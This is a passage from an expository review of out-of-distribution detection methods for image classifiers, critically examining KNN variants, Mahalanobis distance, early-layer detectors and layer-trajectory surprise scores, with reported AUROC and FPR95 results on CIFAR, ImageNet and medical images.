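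They also offer a proof that errors vanish as the spread σ of the ID distances shrinks to zero, provided the average OOD distance stays at least Δ above the average ID distance. They place the threshold halfway across this gap and use Chebyshev's inequality to show that the detector rejects at most a share 4σ²/Δ² of ID images. This bound does not limit how many OOD images it accepts. If half the OOD images had ordinary ID distances and the other half lay 2Δ above the ID average, the assumption would hold, but the detector would miss the first half. The assumed gap also requires the features to differ between ID and OOD images.

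### What the noise results measure

Peng and colleagues report that AUROC for Gaussian noise improves from 79.7% to 94.9%, but this is relative to MSP. Ordinary KNN already reaches 93.4%, so splitting the search adds 1.5 points. FPR95 falls more, from 31.5% to 24.0%. These figures come from the CIFAR-100 WideResNet with damaged CIFAR-100 photographs as OOD inputs, so the classes are familiar and only the image quality has changed.

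D-KNN lowers FPR95 from KNN's 47.7% to 44.5%, averaged over seven kinds of damage. The gains are largest for Gaussian and shot noise and almost zero for frost and zoom blur. This fits the explanation that noise mostly disturbs the residual directions. But KNN already detected noise far better than MSP or Energy did.

### Red ink and black ink

For ink marks on medical images, the useful difference may instead lie in dominant directions. Anthony and colleagues trained classifiers on photographs without ink to tell malignant from benign skin lesions, then tested 40 detectors on photographs with ink. With a ResNet-18, k-NN search reached an AUROC of about 86% for red ink, which resembles the colour of a lesion, and 70% for green, purple and black ink. The Mahalanobis distance reached about 77% for red ink and 64% for the other colours.

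This is surprising because black ink is further from the colours the classifier relies on. Anthony and colleagues call it the invisible gorilla effect, after an experiment in which people counting basketball passes between players in white often failed to see someone in a black gorilla suit. Averaged over ink and coloured measuring charts, AUROC fell by 7.1 points for detectors based on hidden-layer features when the colour was unlike a lesion's, compared with 1.5 points for those based on the classifier's output or penultimate layer.

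The ink comparison rests on only 22 photographs with red ink, compared with 1,481 for purple and 839 for black. In a better test, Anthony and colleagues digitally recoloured the charts, and k-NN scored 89.0% on lesion-coloured charts and 85.9% on black ones, a real but much smaller difference. Their results on metal nuts are weaker evidence because they had only eight images of each ink colour, and they classed blue as similar to the metal and black as dissimilar although the two were almost equally far from the metal's average colour.

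A chest X-ray experiment by Anthony and colleagues gives the clearest evidence that the classifier's task affects which OOD images are detected. The classifier was trained to recognise enlarged hearts, which look bright, and the OOD images had a small square added. The Mahalanobis distance detected bright squares better than dark ones, by 6.31 points of AUROC. When the researchers darkened the hearts in the training images and retrained the network, dark squares became easier to detect than bright ones, by 4.28 points.

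They attribute this loss to colour differences lying mainly along high-variance directions, which the Mahalanobis distance gives little weight. They found a moderate correlation of 0.47 between a direction's variance and how well it distinguished the ink colours. But k-NN search does not underweight these directions, and it lost even more on ink than the Mahalanobis distance did, so underweighting can be only part of the cause.

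The proposed remedy raises a similar doubt about whether the problem is too little weight on colour. It removes from the features the five directions that best separate lesion-coloured artefacts from others. Anthony and colleagues chose these directions using the charts and then tested the removal on ink, where it narrowed the gap for several detectors. If colour had too little weight, removing the colour directions should have widened the gap. The improvement suggests that these directions were hiding useful differences elsewhere in the features.

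A simpler way to improve k-NN was to vary the brightness, contrast and saturation of the training images slightly at random. This raised its AUROC by 4.5 points on red ink and 7.2 on the other colours, and lowered the classifier's accuracy by only 0.1 points, but it made some other detectors worse.

None of these k-NN figures exactly measures the standard KNN detector's performance, because Anthony and colleagues report the best of 330 combinations of layer and k for each kind of artefact, chosen using the OOD images themselves. The choice of layer matters a great deal. At some layers of the ResNet-18, the Mahalanobis distance detected red ink no better than purple or black.

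### Detecting from an earlier layer

In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks Using an Early-Layer Output*, Abdelzad, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) had already proposed using a layer earlier than the penultimate one. They argued that late layers separate the training classes into clusters, so a detector must distinguish OOD inputs from each cluster. In a suitable earlier layer, the whole training set may form a single region with OOD inputs outside it.

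The method reduces each channel of a layer's output to its average absolute value, then fits a one-class support vector machine to these averages for the training images. It repeats this for every layer and keeps the layer with the lowest detection error on a sample of OOD images. It uses the OOD images to choose the layer but not to train the detector.

For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, four OOD collections all led to the same choice, the thirteenth residual layer. This agreement is only limited evidence for that layer, because all four collections (SVHN, Tiny ImageNet and two sets of scenes) can differ from CIFAR-10 in image source and processing as well as in content. A layer that is sensitive to texture and resizing could suit all four and still miss a new kind of animal. The best layer also changed when Abdelzad and colleagues trained the same architecture on CIFAR-100. In medical images,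 the best layer for one artefact can be the worst for another, according to earlier work cited by Anthony and colleagues.

### Following an image through the layers

De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Trajectories Matters*, check how an image's features change from each layer to the next, so they don't have to choose one layer. They average each class's training features at every layer. They then take the class that an image's final features suggest and describe the image by how its features at each layer differ from that class's averages.

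A small network learns from ID images to predict the deviations at one layer from those at the layer before. The surprise score adds up its errors over all layers l and features d:

$$D(x)=\sum_l\sum_d\frac{(r_{l+1,d}-\hat r_{l+1,d})^2}{\hat\sigma_{l,d}^2}$$

Here r̂ is the prediction and σ̂² is the average squared error on ID images. If errors for one feature are typically 0.1, an error of 0.3 adds 9 to the score. As in the Mahalanobis distance, a deviation of a given size adds more to the score where ID images are more predictable.

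De la Jara and colleagues add this surprise to an existing score. They convert both scores to standard deviations from their ID averages, subtract the part of the surprise that the existing score predicts, and add 0.3 times the remainder to the existing score. For example, if an image has a k-NN score of 1.0 and a surprise of 3.0, and its k-NN score predicts a surprise of 0.5, its combined score is 1.0 + 0.3 × (3.0 − 0.5) = 1.75.

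They tested this on 38 networks with CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and two versions of ImageNet as training sets. Adding the surprise score to k-NN lowered FPR95 in 127 of 152 comparisons, by 8.75 points on average. The next table gives the average FPR95, in per cent, separately for near and far OOD images.

| Score | Near, alone | Near, with surprise | Far, alone | Far, with surprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
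| k-NN distance | 51.9 | 46.6 | 29.2 | 18.5 |
| Mahalanobis, normalised features | 42.9 | 40.8 | 24.8 | 19.2 |

k-NN improves twice as much on far-OOD images as on near-OOD ones. De la Jara and colleagues suggest that an unfamiliar object similar to a known class tends to follow that class's usual path through the network, so little distinguishes it from the class. The remaining failures are concentrated in the hardest near-OOD collections for ImageNet. Results also vary by network. k-NN gained an average of 21 points on one vision transformer but did slightly worse on a Swin Transformer.

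It is less clear that the path itself matters, rather than just having features from several layers. The small network predicted earlier layers from later ones more easily than the reverse, and the method worked about as well with the layers in a different fixed order. The gains were smallest for a detector that already combines several layers. The distinction may not matter to a user, since recording the extra layers takes less than 0.4 milliseconds per image.

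Earlier layers can recover information that the penultimate layer has discarded, which no reweighting of the final features can do. A fixed network computes each layer from the one before, so a later layer cannot contain a difference between ID and OOD inputs that was absent earlier. De la Jara and colleagues express this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. If P and Q are the distributions of ID and OOD features at a given layer, then

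$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_{l+1}\,\Vert\,Q_{l+1})\le D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_l\,\Vert\,Q_l)$$

In the mushroom example, the penultimate features of the two edible species contain nothing about colour, so D-KNN would miss the poisonous species just as KNN does. An early layer might still record the cap's colour, but it would also record far more variation in shape. By the same inequality, the raw pixels contain at least as much information as any layer, yet nearest-neighbour search on them works badly. An earlier layer helps only if it still contains the relevant difference and the score gives that difference enough weight.
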